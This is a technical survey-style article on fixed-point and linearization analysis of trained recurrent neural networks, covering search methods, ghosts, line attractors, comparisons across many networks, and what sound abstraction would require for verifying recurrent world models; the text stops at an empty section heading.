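# Fixed-point and linearization analysis of trained recurrent networks

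## Recurrent networks, fixed points and abstractions

Fixed-point and linearization analysis is a way to find out how a trained recurrent neural network does its task. A recurrent neural network takes in a sequence one item at a time and carries a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. Because training tunes the weights automatically, the people who trained a network may have little idea why it works. The analyst treats the network as a dynamical system, a rule for turning the present state into the next one, and looks for states that the rule leaves unchanged or nearly unchanged. Near each of these states, the analyst approximates the rule with a linear one that is simple enough to interpret.

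The technique developed in computational neuroscience, where researchers train recurrent networks as models of neural circuits. In *Opening the black box*, Sussillo and Barak (2013) described it and applied it to three trained networks: a three-bit memory, a sine-wave generator controlled by its input, and a two-point moving average. In each case, they could infer the network's mechanism from its fixed points and the linear dynamics around them.

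Recurrent networks also serve as world models, which are learned simulators where an artificial agent plans or practises. Here one might want to prove that no simulated run reaches a forbidden state, as well as explain the network's mechanism. Such a proof needs several things that a good explanation does not.

### States, inputs and linear approximations

Write h for the hidden state and u for the input. In discrete time the network is a map

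h(t+1) = F(h(t), u(t)),

and in continuous time it is a differential equation

dh/dt = f(h(t), u(t)),

where f gives the velocity of the state instead of its next value. The two are close relatives. To simulate the second on a computer, one usually takes small steps of length Δ, and h + Δf(h, u) is then a discrete map like the first.

A fixed point is a state h* that does not change while the input u is held constant, so F(h*, u) = h* in discrete time and f(h*, u) = 0 in continuous time. Each fixed point is defined for a particular input. For example, *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020), which studies networks that classify reviews, concentrates on fixed points at zero input. A slow point is a state that the update changes, but only very slightly. In practice, analysts find both by numerical search.

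*Linear Analysis of RNN Dynamics* (Pollock, 2020), a tutorial given at MIT, works through the standard linear approximation of a network's dynamics near a fixed point h*. It expands the update as a Taylor series in a small displacement η = h − h* and drops every term beyond first order. This gives η(t+1) ≈ Jη(t) in discrete time and dη/dt ≈ Jη in continuous time. The entry in row i and column j of the Jacobian matrix J is the rate at which unit i's next value (or its velocity, in continuous time) changes as unit j's present value changes.

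An eigenvector of J is a direction that J only stretches or shrinks, by a factor equal to its eigenvalue λ. The eigenvalues show whether a fixed point is stable, but the rule differs between continuous and discrete time.

| | Discrete time | Continuous time |
|---|---|---|
| Growth factor of a displacement after time t | λ^t | e^(λt) |
| Attracting direction | absolute value of λ below 1 | real part of λ below 0 |
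| Repelling direction | absolute value of λ above 1 | real part of λ above 0 |
| Linear test inconclusive | absolute value exactly 1 | real part exactly 0 |

An eigenvalue of 0.5 means decay in a discrete-time network but growth in a continuous-time one, which is easy to miss when comparing papers. Complex eigenvalues add rotation, so the state spirals in or out.

If all the eigenvalues fall in the attracting range, the fixed point is an attractor, meaning that all nearby states converge to it. If some fall in the attracting range and others in the repelling range, it is a saddle. An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of starting states that converge to it. A cycle or a chaotic set can also be an attractor.

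### A network that stores one bit

The smallest useful example has one unit, with state x and input u:

x(t+1) = tanh(2x(t) + u).

The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. With u = 0, a fixed point must satisfy x = tanh(2x), which has three solutions, 0, about +0.9575 and about −0.9575. With a single unit, the Jacobian is the slope of the update, which equals 2(1 − x²) at a fixed point. At 0 the slope is 2, so a small displacement doubles at every step and the point is unstable. At the other two points the slope is about 0.166, so a small displacement loses about five-sixths of its size at every step and both points are stable.

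Starting from 0.1, the state passes through 0.197, 0.375, 0.636, 0.854 and 0.936, and two steps later it is at 0.957. Every positive starting state converges to +0.9575 and every negative one to −0.9575, so the two basins meet at 0. A one-dimensional system cannot have a saddle, but in larger networks saddles often sit on such boundaries. The sign of the state therefore stores one bit, which a single strong input can rewrite. One step with u = −3 takes the state from +0.9575 to about −0.795, and once u returns to 0 the state settles at −0.9575.

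The example also shows how quickly a linear description can go wrong. The linearization at 0 predicts 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and then 1.6, which the network cannot produce because tanh never exceeds 1. The true fourth value is 0.854. Choosing a different linear model would not solve the problem because, as *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) points out, a region where the dynamics reduce to linear ones cannot contain several isolated fixed points, or a cycle. Describing the whole bit requires at least one linear model per fixed point, and some account of how the state moves between the regions where those models apply.

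The usual theoretical justification for this approach is the Hartman–Grobman theorem. *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021) cites it for the claim that, in some domain near a hyperbolic fixed point (one with no eigenvalue on the borderline in the table), a nonlinear system behaves qualitatively like its linearization. The theorem doesn't specify how large that domain is or how large the linearization's error is within it.

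### Recurrent world models

A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment will respond to an agent's actions. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, write it as a probability distribution over the next state, observation and reward, given the current state and action. Many world models are not recurrent networks. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, notes that DreamerV4, the latest Dreamer agent, uses a video model built on a transformer. But the recurrent design of the earlier Dreamer agents is still used, for example in *DWMP* (2026), a system for getting humanoid robots over obstacles.

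That design is the recurrent state-space model, or RSSM, which Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, introduced for an agent called PlaNet. Its state has a deterministic part h and a random part z. With a for the agent's action, one step is

h(t) = f(h(t−1), z(t−1), a(t−1)), then z(t) drawn at random from p(z | h(t)).

The function f is a recurrent network that takes the action as input. Other networks predict the observation and the reward from h and z together. Hafner and colleagues argued for using both a deterministic and a random part. A purely deterministic model cannot represent several possible futures, and a planner easily exploits its mistakes. A purely random model has trouble carrying information across many steps, because the information has to pass through repeated random draws.

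The model runs in two modes. While the agent is acting in its environment, an encoder chooses z(t) using both h(t) and the latest observation, so z(t) reflects what is actually happening. An imagined rollout has no observations, so the model draws z(t) from its own prediction p(z | h(t)). The agent's policy then picks an action from the resulting state, and f uses the state and action to compute h(t+1). DreamerV3, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) presented in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, trains its policy on imagined rollouts with a prediction horizon of 16 steps. In a separate demonstration, its world model predicted the next 45 frames of a maze from five images and the full sequence of actions.

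A running RSSM generally has no fixed points, because the random part of its state changes at every step. An analyst can hold the action constant and replace each random draw with its average or most likely value. The resulting noiseless system can have ordinary fixed points, but they are properties of that system rather than of the original RSSM. Imagined rollouts do seem to have attractors of some kind. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) reports that rollouts drift toward familiar regions of the state space even where the real environment does something else.

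Researchers have mostly judged learned world models on how well they predict. *Reduced-Order Models* (2026) lists the usual measures as rollout accuracy, task reward and perceptual quality, and contrasts them with verification. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) calls for models that are "not only predictive but also formally analyzable". Fixed-point analysis is a candidate method for making models formally analyzable, since it turns a large opaque network into a handful of small linear systems.

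### Explanation and sound abstraction

Fixed-point analysis is motivated by the hypothesis, stated explicitly in the 2021 paper on Jacobian switching systems, that the linear dynamics around a trained network's fixed and slow points describe well how it solves its task. A description can satisfy this hypothesis and still be off by some unmeasured amount everywhere. For example, "the state has two stable values, and inputs push it from one to the other" is a good explanation of the one-unit network, but it isn't precise enough to determine whether an input of −1 will flip the bit.

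Formal verification, the field concerned with proving that systems meet their requirements, sets a different standard for abstraction. In *Neural Abstractions*, Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2023) describe abstraction as replacing a model with a simpler one in such a way that verification results for the simpler model also hold for the original. In *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, Abate (2025) stresses that an abstract model "isn't just a mere approximation" of the concrete one, but must stand in a definite relation to it. The same paper classes local linearization and eigenvalue inspection separately, as analytical methods.

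*Neural Abstractions* derives the relation from an error bound. It first proves that the simple model's velocity differs from the true one by at most ε throughout a region of states. It then adds to the simple model a disturbance that can take any value up to ε at any moment. Every trajectory of the true system within the region is also a trajectory of the disturbed model, because the difference between the two velocities is always a permitted disturbance. Finally, it shows that no trajectory of the disturbed model reaches a bad state. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (Mathiesen, Laurenti and colleagues, 2025) also treats a certified error as a bounded disturbance.

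The one-unit network is small enough to do this by hand. Take u = 0 and the states from 0.9 to 1. On that interval the linear model around the upper fixed point,

x(t+1) = 0.9575 + 0.166(x(t) − 0.9575),

differs from the true update by less than 0.0012. (The update curves the same way throughout the interval, so the error is largest at an endpoint, and evaluating both endpoints gives the bound.) Add a disturbance of up to 0.0012 in either direction. The disturbed model sends the whole interval into the range from about 0.946 to 0.966, which lies inside the interval. Hence the real network, started anywhere between 0.9 and 1 with no input, never drops below 0.9. The same linear model that explained the bit has now proved something about it, and the extra ingredients were an interval and a number.

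A property proved for the disturbed model also holds for the network, but a failed proof does not show that the network is unsafe, because the bound may be loose. For example, after one step from this interval the true state is always below 0.965, but the disturbed model allows slightly higher values, so we cannot use it to prove this.

The practical obstacle is model size. Abate and colleagues noted that the largest model in the annual verification competition for nonlinear systems had seven variables. The hidden state of a world model typically has hundreds or more.

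### Five requirements

*Neural Abstractions* bounds the error over one whole region, so it doesn't need to establish where trajectories end up. A fixed-point reduction combines several local descriptions, so to be a sound abstraction it must also establish where trajectories end up.

1. A complete inventory of attractors. Finding some is not enough, since the missing one may be the unsafe one, and a list of fixed points can omit attractors that are not points. Change the weight in the example from 2 to −2, and the only fixed point left is 0, which is unstable. The network in fact ends up hopping between +0.9575 and −0.9575 forever, a cycle that no search for fixed points of the one-step update would turn up.

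2. A region in which each local description holds, with a stated error. The regions also have to join up, or a separate argument has to cover the states between them. In the example, the interval from 0.9 to 1 leaves out most of the upper basin.

3. Coverage of every allowed input. Fixed points describe a network under constant input, while a world model receives a new action at each step. A proof has to hold for all permitted sequences of actions, or for a fixed policy whose choices are part of the system under study.

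4. An account of noise. The original RSSM draws z from a Gaussian distribution, which has no largest value, so no finite disturbance bound covers every draw. DreamerV3 uses discrete categories instead and mixes 1% of a uniform distribution into their probabilities, which leaves every category possible at every step. A guarantee can be probabilistic. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) proves one with two layers: with a chosen confidence over the training data, a fresh run is safe with at least a chosen probability. That result assumes the fresh run comes from the same environment as the data. *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* (2025) similarly attaches a confidence level to the relation between a system and its abstraction.

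5. A link to the outputs that safety concerns. "Unsafe" usually means something about a robot's position, a predicted image or an action, while fixed points live in the hidden state. A small error in the hidden state is reassuring only together with a bound on how far the output can move in response. Even then the proof is about the world model, and the real environment may differ from it.

Case studies, comparisons between networks, prediction tests, theorems, computer-checked proofs and measurements in world models address different requirements. Each counts as evidence for safety only on the requirements it meets, even if it is convincing as an explanation.

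## Case studies: numerical searches in single trained networks

Most fixed-point analyses search numerically for the fixed points of a single trained network. The usual search method comes from *Opening the black box*, and later studies have changed its settings more than its design.

### The search procedure

Sussillo and Barak turned the task of finding fixed points into a minimization problem. For a continuous-time network with velocity f, they defined

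q(h) = ½ |f(h, u)|²,

which is half the squared speed of the state. This quantity is never negative, and it is zero exactly at the fixed points. In discrete time, the change over one step, F(h, u) − h, takes the place of the velocity. The search then goes as follows.

1. Choose an input and hold it constant. If the task uses brief pulses, the usual choice is zero, since the analyst wants to know what the network does between pulses.
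2. Run the network on its task and pick starting states at random from those it visits.
3. From each starting state, adjust h to lower q, leaving the weights alone, until q stops falling or passes a chosen cut-off.
4. Discard the results where q is still too high, and merge those that coincide.
5. Compute the Jacobian at each remaining point, with its eigenvalues and eigenvectors. The eigenvectors of the repelling eigenvalues show the directions in which the state leaves.
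6. Run the network from states nudged slightly in those directions to see where they end up.

There are simpler ways to find some fixed points. Running the network forwards finds attractors, and running it backwards finds points that repel in every direction. Neither finds saddles, because a state near a saddle escapes along the repelling directions when time runs forwards and along the attracting directions when time runs backwards. Sussillo and Barak illustrated their search on a pair of equations,

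dx₁/dt = (1 − x₁²)x₂ and dx₂/dt = x₁/2 − x₂,

with attractors at (1, ½) and (−1, −½) and a saddle at the origin. The eigenvalues at the saddle are about 0.37 and −1.37, so some displacement grows whichever way time runs. But q is zero at the saddle and positive all around it, so a minimization that starts close enough converges to it.

With u = 0, the one-unit network also has an unstable fixed point at 0, which forward runs miss. Running the network from 0.1 leads to the attractor at 0.9575, but minimizing q in small steps from 0.1 leads to 0. The minimization reaches 0 from any starting state between 0 and about 0.44, and reaches 0.9575 from larger ones. The set of starting states from which the search reaches a fixed point therefore differs from a basin of attraction, and it may be small.

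The minimization can also stop at a local minimum of q where the state is still moving. This happens because the gradient of q is the transposed Jacobian times the velocity, and this product can be zero even when the velocity is not. Such points are still useful.

### The flip-flop, the sine generator and the moving average

The three-bit flip-flop network had 1,000 units, three inputs and three outputs. Each input was mostly zero but occasionally delivered a pulse of +1 or −1. The matching output had to hold the sign of the latest pulse and ignore the other two inputs, so the network had to store eight memories. Sussillo and Barak drove it through all the transitions between memories, started searches from 600 randomly chosen visited states, and found 26 distinct fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each memory. Sixteen were saddles with a single unstable direction, and runs started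 just off them ended at memories. The other two had four unstable directions each and no obvious function.

To test whether the network switches by way of the saddles, the input pulse for one transition was increased from 0 to 1 in small steps. The trajectories passed closer to a saddle with each step, then crossed to the other memory. This is good evidence for the mechanism because it shows what determines whether a pulse is strong enough to cause a switch. Nobody had designed the saddles into the network. If the eight memories are pictured as the corners of a cube, there are more saddles than the cube's twelve edges, and some pairs of memories have more than one saddle between them.

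The sine generator had 200 units and a constant input that selected one of 51 frequencies, from 0.1 to 0.6 radians per unit of time. The input had to stay on during the search because the fixed points depend on it. Each frequency had a fixed point in the middle of the oscillation, with two unstable directions and a complex pair of eigenvalues. The imaginary part of these eigenvalues closely matched the target frequency in all 51 cases.

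The match in frequency is surprising because the oscillation runs far from the fixed point. Sussillo and Barak found that, in the Taylor expansion, the linear term was at least twice the size of the quadratic one for all 51 trajectories. This helps explain the match, but the quadratic term could still be half as large as the linear one. The linear model also predicts an oscillation that grows forever, so the nonlinear terms must keep the real oscillation's amplitude steady. The attractor in this network is the cycle itself, and the search found only the unstable fixed point inside it.

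The third network, with 100 units, had to output the average of the last two input pulses, each with a random value between −1 and 1. This requires remembering two numbers, which a plane of fixed points could hold. The trained network had an approximate version of such a plane, a two-dimensional sheet of slow points. At each slow point, two eigenvalues were close to zero and perturbations in all other directions decayed quickly. The search also found two points on the sheet with q around 10⁻²¹, which Sussillo and Barak treated as fixed points while noting that they might not be exact. The state drifted visibly along the sheet over runs of 1,000 seconds, but a normal trial took only about 30 seconds, too short for the drift to matter.

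Linearizing at a slow point needs more care than at a fixed point because the expansion has a constant term, the nonzero velocity at the slow point. The linear term has to outweigh both this constant and the quadratic term, so the displacement from the slow point must be large enough for the first and small enough for the second. If the approximation holds anywhere, it holds in a ring around the slow point.

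Sussillo and Barak tested the reduction most directly on the moving-average network. They replaced the network with a switching linear copy, which at each moment followed the linear dynamics of the nearest of 2,000 slow points. The full network still processed each one-second pulse before the copy took over. When a new pulse arrives, the network has to store its value as the latest one and move the previous value into second place. The copy's mean squared error relative to the network was 0.0067 for storing the new value and 0.074 for moving the old one, or typical errors of about 0.08 and 0.27. The copy reproduced the mechanism but lost nearly all of the precision of the network, whose own mean squared error on the task was around 10⁻⁷.

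The next experiment added random noise to the recurrent weights. At a noise level of 0.006, the sheet was still in roughly the same place, although the state drifted along it faster and a new fixed point had appeared away from it. The network still worked, with an average squared error below 0.01. Theorems describe when slow sheets survive such changes, but this experiment only measured survival in one case.

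### Ghosts

A local minimum of q where q is not zero often marks the place where two fixed points used to be. *Opening the black box* gives a worked example with two variables and a parameter a:

dx₁/dt = x₂ − (x₁² + ¼ + a)

dx₂/dt = x₁ − x₂.

At a fixed point the second equation requires x₁ = x₂, and the first then becomes (x₁ − ½)² = −a. For negative a there are two solutions, a saddle and an attractor. They merge at a = 0, which is known as a saddle-node bifurcation, and for positive a there are none. But q still has a local minimum at (½, ½ + a/2), where the velocity is (−a/2, −a/2). Sussillo and Barak call this the ghost of a fixed point. For small displacements d₁ and d₂ from it, the linear approximation is

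dd₁/dt = −d₁ + d₂ − a/2

dd₂/dt = d₁ − d₂ − a/2.

The matrix here has rows (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Its eigenvalues are 0, in the direction (1, 1), and −2, in the direction (1, −1). The preprint mistakenly gives the second eigenvalue as −√2. Nearby states therefore fall quickly onto a diagonal line and then drift slowly along it, so all trajectories in the neighbourhood pass through this narrow channel.

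In *Ghost mechanism*, Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues (2025) extended the definition to networks of any size. They reserve the term "slow point" for a strict local minimum of q where the velocity is nonzero. At such a point, the velocity is a left eigenvector of the Jacobian with eigenvalue zero. A ghost is a slow point where every left eigenvector perpendicular to the velocity has an eigenvalue with negative real part, so the state can linger only along one channel. This excludes slow points with other unstable directions, which would push nearby states away.

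Close to a ghost, Dinc and colleagues reduce the motion along the channel to one equation,

dκ/dt = r + κ²,

where κ measures the position and r is a small positive number. A state that starts at the ghost takes a time of π/(2√r) to escape, and the whole passage takes twice as long. In the two-variable example r works out as a/4, so the passage takes about 2π/√a. With a = 0.01, that is 63 units of time, and dividing a by 100 makes it ten times longer.

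Networks can use the slow passage near a ghost as a timer. Dinc and colleagues trained networks of 100 units on short-term memory tasks and searched for ghosts by minimizing q. One network had to remember a cue and respond after a delay. For one of the two cues, a ghost delayed the response. For the other, the state took a curved path that used up the waiting time, so a list of fixed points and ghosts would explain the delay for only one cue.

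The one-unit network has a ghost too, which shows why the cut-off on q matters. The lower attractor disappears when the constant input exceeds about 0.533. With u = 0.54, a state that starts at −0.9575 slows down near −0.71, where it moves by only 0.0036 per step. It spends about twenty steps between −0.75 and −0.65 and changes sign after 42 steps. At the slowest point, q is 6.4 × 10⁻⁶. A search with a cut-off of 10⁻⁸ would reject this point, but one with a cut-off of 10⁻⁵ would accept it as a fixed point, and the analyst might conclude that the stored bit survives this input indefinitely.

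### A line attractor in sentiment classifiers

The first networks studied with this method were trained on simple artificial tasks. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues applied it to networks that judge whether reviews are positive or negative. Their main example was an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control its memory, trained on Yelp reviews.

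For the search, the paper cites FixedPointFinder, a software toolbox for finding and characterizing the fixed points of recurrent networks (Golub and Sussillo, 2018). With the input at zero, the search found about 500 approximate fixed points. These lay along a curve that ran in the direction the output layer reads. Positive words pushed the state one way along the curve, negative words the other way, and neutral words barely moved it. The network essentially kept a running count of positive and negative words.

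The eigenvalues determine how long the count lasts. An eigenvalue λ corresponds to a memory of 1/|ln|λ|| words. The slowest direction had an eigenvalue of about 0.999, or a memory of about 1,000 words, and the next two had memories of about 100 words. The average Yelp review is about 175 words long, so only a few directions can carry information from its beginning to its end.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues also measured how well the linear approximation predicts the state. Over a single step, the error was around 10%. Over many steps, the errors built up and the trajectories diverged, and the linearized network classified reviews much worse than the original. A linear model trained directly on the task came within about 3% of the LSTM. Linear dynamics can therefore handle most of this task, but those taken from the network's Jacobians do not adequately replace the network.

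The network also uses word order, which a count of positive and negative words ignores. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, by two of the same researchers, examines this effect. When they shuffled the words of each review, the accuracy of a similar network fell by about 4%, nearly to the level of a model that only counts words. They found that words such as "not" and "extremely" push the state off the line for five to ten steps, and that the network responds differently to other words during that time. In networks trained on a small artificial language, mathematically removing the corresponding component removed the effect of these words. The two-dimensional plots that reveal the line do not show these departures, which the researchers found by looking for words that change the network's sensitivity to its next input. The first account was therefore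 correct but incomplete, even though the analysis behind it had found hundreds of fixed points.

### Starting states and cut-offs in recent work

There is still no standard for how many starting states to use or how slow a point has to be to count. Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026), in *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, studied networks of 100 units that switch between four rhythms. For each rhythm they analysed, they used six starting states: the average state during the rhythm and five small random variations of it. All six led to the same point, which suggests that there is no other fixed point very close by but gives little information about the rest of the state space.

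Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026), in *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, searched for fixed points from more than 25,000 starting states in networks with only 10 or 16 hidden units. These networks sort requests to a voice assistant into seven categories. The search found three to five attractors, depending on the network, which is too few for each category to have its own.

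Abulikemu, Radmard and colleagues (2025), in *Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network*, trained networks on memory tasks, with connections modelled on brain scans of people with and without schizophrenia. For each memory period, they started searches from 1,000 states and kept the 100 slowest results instead of setting a fixed speed cut-off. The points they kept were therefore closer to true fixed points in some networks than in others, which complicates their comparison of stability.

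Even similar cut-offs can mean different things, because the studies define q differently. The last column of the table converts each cut-off to the largest change in the state it allows over one step, measured as the length of the change vector.

| Study | Starting states | Quantity | Cut-off | Largest change per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maheswaranathan and colleagues | many; about 500 points kept | squared change divided by number of units N | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁴ × √N |
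| Abulikemu and colleagues | 1,000 per memory period | half the squared change | slowest 100 kept; on average about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ and 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | about 1.7 × 10⁻³ |
| Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues | over 25,000 | half the squared change | 10⁻⁸ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Yamaguti and Nakamura | 6 per rhythm | squared change | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁵ |

The points Yamaguti and Nakamura found had a squared change below 10⁻¹⁸, far smaller than their cut-off required. For the flip-flop, Sussillo and Barak had set the optimizer's tolerance to 10⁻³⁰.

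The value of q also depends on the time step. When a discrete network approximates a continuous one with steps of length Δ, the change per step is Δ times the velocity, so q is proportional to Δ². Halving the time step divides q by four at every point, though the underlying dynamics are the same. A meaningful cut-off would depend on how long the network has to run and how much drift its task can tolerate. If the speed stays the same, a change of 10⁻⁴ per unit per word adds up to at most about 0.02 per unit over a Yelp review, but over a million steps the bound is 100, which is too large to rule out substantial drift.

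### Perturbation tests and missing fixed points

Researchers can test a proposed mechanism's predictions by interfering with the network. In a network that used largely the same units to produce two different rhythms, Yamaguti and Nakamura found a separate unstable fixed point for each rhythm. The eigenvalues at these points predicted oscillations at 27.7 and 34.4 Hz. When the researchers let the network run freely from the average state of each rhythm, it oscillated at 26.6 and 32.0 Hz. The predictions are good but not exact, as expected from a linear model of a large oscillation.

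They also tested which units matter in all 20 of their trained networks by freezing the output of selected units at its average value. Freezing the fastest 10% of units reduced the power of the two faster rhythms to essentially zero in the median network. Freezing the slowest 10% left 79% of the power in one and 96% in the other. These results are causal evidence about the units, but they do not test the role of the fixed points, which were analysed in detail in only one network.

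Interventions can confirm that a known fixed point matters, but they cannot reveal one that the search never reached. The search of the flip-flop network found 26 fixed points and must have missed at least one. The published equations for that network have no constant term, and tanh(−x) = −tanh(x), so with zero input the mirror image −h of any fixed point h is also a fixed point. The origin is a fixed point and is its own mirror image, so the total number must be odd if it is finite.

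The Poincaré–Hopf theorem shows that the gap is larger. It applies to this network because the state always moves inwards when it is far enough from the origin. If every fixed point with an even number of unstable directions counts as +1 and every one with an odd number counts as −1, the total must be +1, provided that no fixed point has an eigenvalue of exactly zero. The eight attractors, sixteen saddles and two other points give 8 − 16 + 2 = −6, so there must be at least seven more fixed points with an even number of unstable directions.

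The missing points may well be irrelevant to the flip-flop task, since Sussillo and Barak searched near the states that the network visits. But the count does not rule out that some of them are attractors, because an attractor has zero unstable directions and zero is even. A similar rule holds for discrete-time networks with bounded states, where the number of fixed points must be odd if no eigenvalue is exactly 1. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues found twelve in one of their networks, so either their search missed at least one, despite using thousands of starting states, or at least one of the twelve is a slow point rather than a true fixed point.

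This kind of count can show that a list of fixed points is incomplete, but an incomplete list can also pass, because a missing attractor and a missing saddle cancel out. Starting the search from more states makes a miss less likely, but only a proof of completeness, which is feasible for some networks, can rule it out.

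## Comparisons across many networks and against known dynamics

The fixed points of a trained network could reflect its task, or only its architecture and initial random weights. To tell these apart, researchers train many networks on the same task and compare them. They also test their methods on simulated systems with known dynamics, so they can recognize wrong answers.

### Shared fixed-point structure

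In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks. The networks covered all 96 combinations of four architectures (a plain recurrent network and three gated ones), two activation functions, three sizes and four regularization strengths, with 30 random seeds for each combination. The tasks were the three-bit flip-flop, the sine generator and context-dependent integration, where a network must keep a running total of one noisy input and ignore another.

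For the flip-flop, they turned each network into a graph whose nodes are its fixed points. They started 100 runs close to each fixed point and recorded where the runs ended. Each edge of the graph gives the probability that a run starting near one fixed point ends at another. Three copies of the one-unit network, one per bit, give an example. Each copy has three fixed points, so the combined network has 27. Eight are attractors at the corners of a cube. Twelve saddles with one unstable direction sit at the midpoints of the cube's edges, six with two unstable directions sit on its faces, and the fixed point at the origin has three unstable directions. A run that starts near a saddle on one of the cube's edges ends at one of the two corners on that edge.

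The trained networks also had eight attractors, plus saddles with one, two or three unstable directions. The graphs varied little between architectures, but the geometry of the activity varied a lot. Maheswaranathan and colleagues measured geometric similarity by finding the linear transformations that best correlate the main directions of activity in two networks. The networks clustered by architecture and activation function on this measure. In one comparison, a trained tanh network resembled untrained networks more than it resembled a trained ReLU network, so geometric similarity is weak evidence that two networks compute in the same way.

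Results on the other tasks were similar but less uniform. Sine generators of every architecture had one fixed point per frequency, as Sussillo and Barak's did. All the integrators had an approximate line attractor, but its structure still depended on the activation function. Plain networks stored the total along a single direction with an eigenvalue near 1, while gated networks spread it over many.

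The graph comparison only works between networks with the same number of fixed points, so Maheswaranathan and colleagues discarded the networks that did not have the most common number. These made up less than 10% of the population. Discarding them is reasonable for finding the typical mechanism, but they are the networks most likely to work differently.

### Tasks with several solutions

Other tasks produce more variety. Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, began with a network of two units,

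dx/dt = −x + W tanh(x),

which had to move from the state (1, 0) to (0, 1) in 10 units of time. They trained 10,000 copies from random starting weights. Some had an attractor near the target, some had a cycle that passed near it, and some passed through it before decaying to zero. All of these satisfy the task, which says nothing about what happens after time 10.

Turner and colleagues then trained 400 plain networks of 20 to 50 units on each of three larger tasks. In delayed discrimination, a network must compare the sizes of two pulses separated by a delay. One network stored the first pulse using slow points, and another used cycles. Both did well on the training data, but with larger pulses and longer delays, the output of the network that used cycles started to oscillate. In interval reproduction, a network must wait for as long as the gap between two pulses. They simulated these networks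 for a long time and compressed the results into graphs of the networks' behaviour. Four types of graph covered 93% of the networks. Among GRUs, a gated architecture, the most common type was one that none of the 400 plain networks had.

These results are compatible with the earlier ones. Turner and colleagues also examined context-dependent integration and found that networks trained on it differed in degree rather than in kind. They conjecture that solutions to the earlier tasks look universal because those tasks require an informative output at every moment, whereas their own tasks require one only at the end of a trial. The two-unit network fits this idea, since its solutions differ most where the task does not constrain them.

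### Comparing dynamics without fixed points

Fixed-point graphs are awkward for networks that rely on passing activity, or that have different numbers of fixed points. Dynamical similarity analysis, which Ostrow and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids both problems. It takes recorded activity from each network, expands it into a higher-dimensional space (for example, by adding delayed copies) and fits a matrix A that predicts the next step. This matrix approximates the Koopman operator, a linear description of a nonlinear system. The distance between networks x and y is then

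d(x, y) = min over C of ‖A_x − C A_y C⁻¹‖,

where C can be any rotation or reflection, and the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The researcher does not need to find any fixed points.

Dynamical similarity analysis (DSA) has been useful in practice. *Dynamical similarity analysis can identify compositional dynamics developing in RNNs* (2024) tested similarity measures on simulated attractors and on networks during learning, and later researchers cite it as evidence that DSA handles noise better than geometric measures do. But in *Beyond DSA*, Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026) showed that the DSA distance between two systems, whether small or large, can't establish whether they compute in the same way. They count two systems as computing in the same way if relabelling the states of one turns it into the other. The distance can be small even when no relabelling exists, because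 a rotation can still match the systems' operators perfectly. It can also be large when a relabelling does exist, because many valid relabellings are not rotations.

A small example shows the second problem. The matrix with rows (0.5, 1) and (0, 0.2) and the diagonal matrix with entries 0.5 and 0.2 describe the same linear system in different coordinates. The distance between them is about 0.88, but the diagonal matrix is only 0.54 from the zero matrix, which sends every state to zero in one step.

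### What changes the spread

In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) used this distance to study what makes solutions vary. They trained 3,400 networks on flip-flops, sine generation, delayed discrimination and path integration (tracking a position from speed and direction), with 50 networks in each basic condition. They measured how much the networks differed in dynamics, weights and behaviour, using the error when a trial or delay is twice as long as in training as the measure of behaviour.

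| Change | Spread in dynamics | Spread in weights | Spread in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | lower | higher | lower |
| Stronger feature learning | lower | higher | higher |
| Larger network | lower | lower | lower |
| Low-rank or sparse weights | lower | lower | lower |

They made tasks harder by adding input and output channels, lengthening the delay, or requiring a second output. In delayed discrimination, for example, requiring networks to report the size of the difference as well as its sign made their dynamics more alike. One would expect this if extra demands rule out some solutions.

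Feature learning is the degree to which training reshapes a network's internal representations instead of reusing its random initial ones. Networks with stronger feature learning had more similar dynamics on the training task but behaved less alike on longer trials. Huang and colleagues held the strength of feature learning fixed when they tested the effect of network size. Without this control, widening a network can weaken feature learning and make the dynamics more varied.

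Networks may consistently arrive at the same solution because of how they are trained, not because the task requires it. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes a method that trains networks one after another and penalizes each for activity that can be linearly predicted from the activity of earlier networks. On every task tested, the resulting networks kept information in changing patterns of activity, without using fixed-point attractors or slow manifolds. Some did better than ordinary networks under difficult new conditions.

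In *Disentangling Representations through Multi-Task Learning*, Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024) prove that a task can require every optimal system to represent the same information. In their task, a system receives noisy measurements of a point in D dimensions and, for each of several flat boundaries, must give the probability that the point lies on a particular side. Each probability determines how far the best estimate of the point is from that boundary, relative to the noise. If the boundaries face in D independent directions, these distances determine the estimate, so every optimal system must contain it. The plain recurrent networks they trained on two-dimensional points stored the estimate in a continuous attractor. But the theorem constrains only what the state contains, so a different mechanism could also satisfy it.

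### Tests with a known answer

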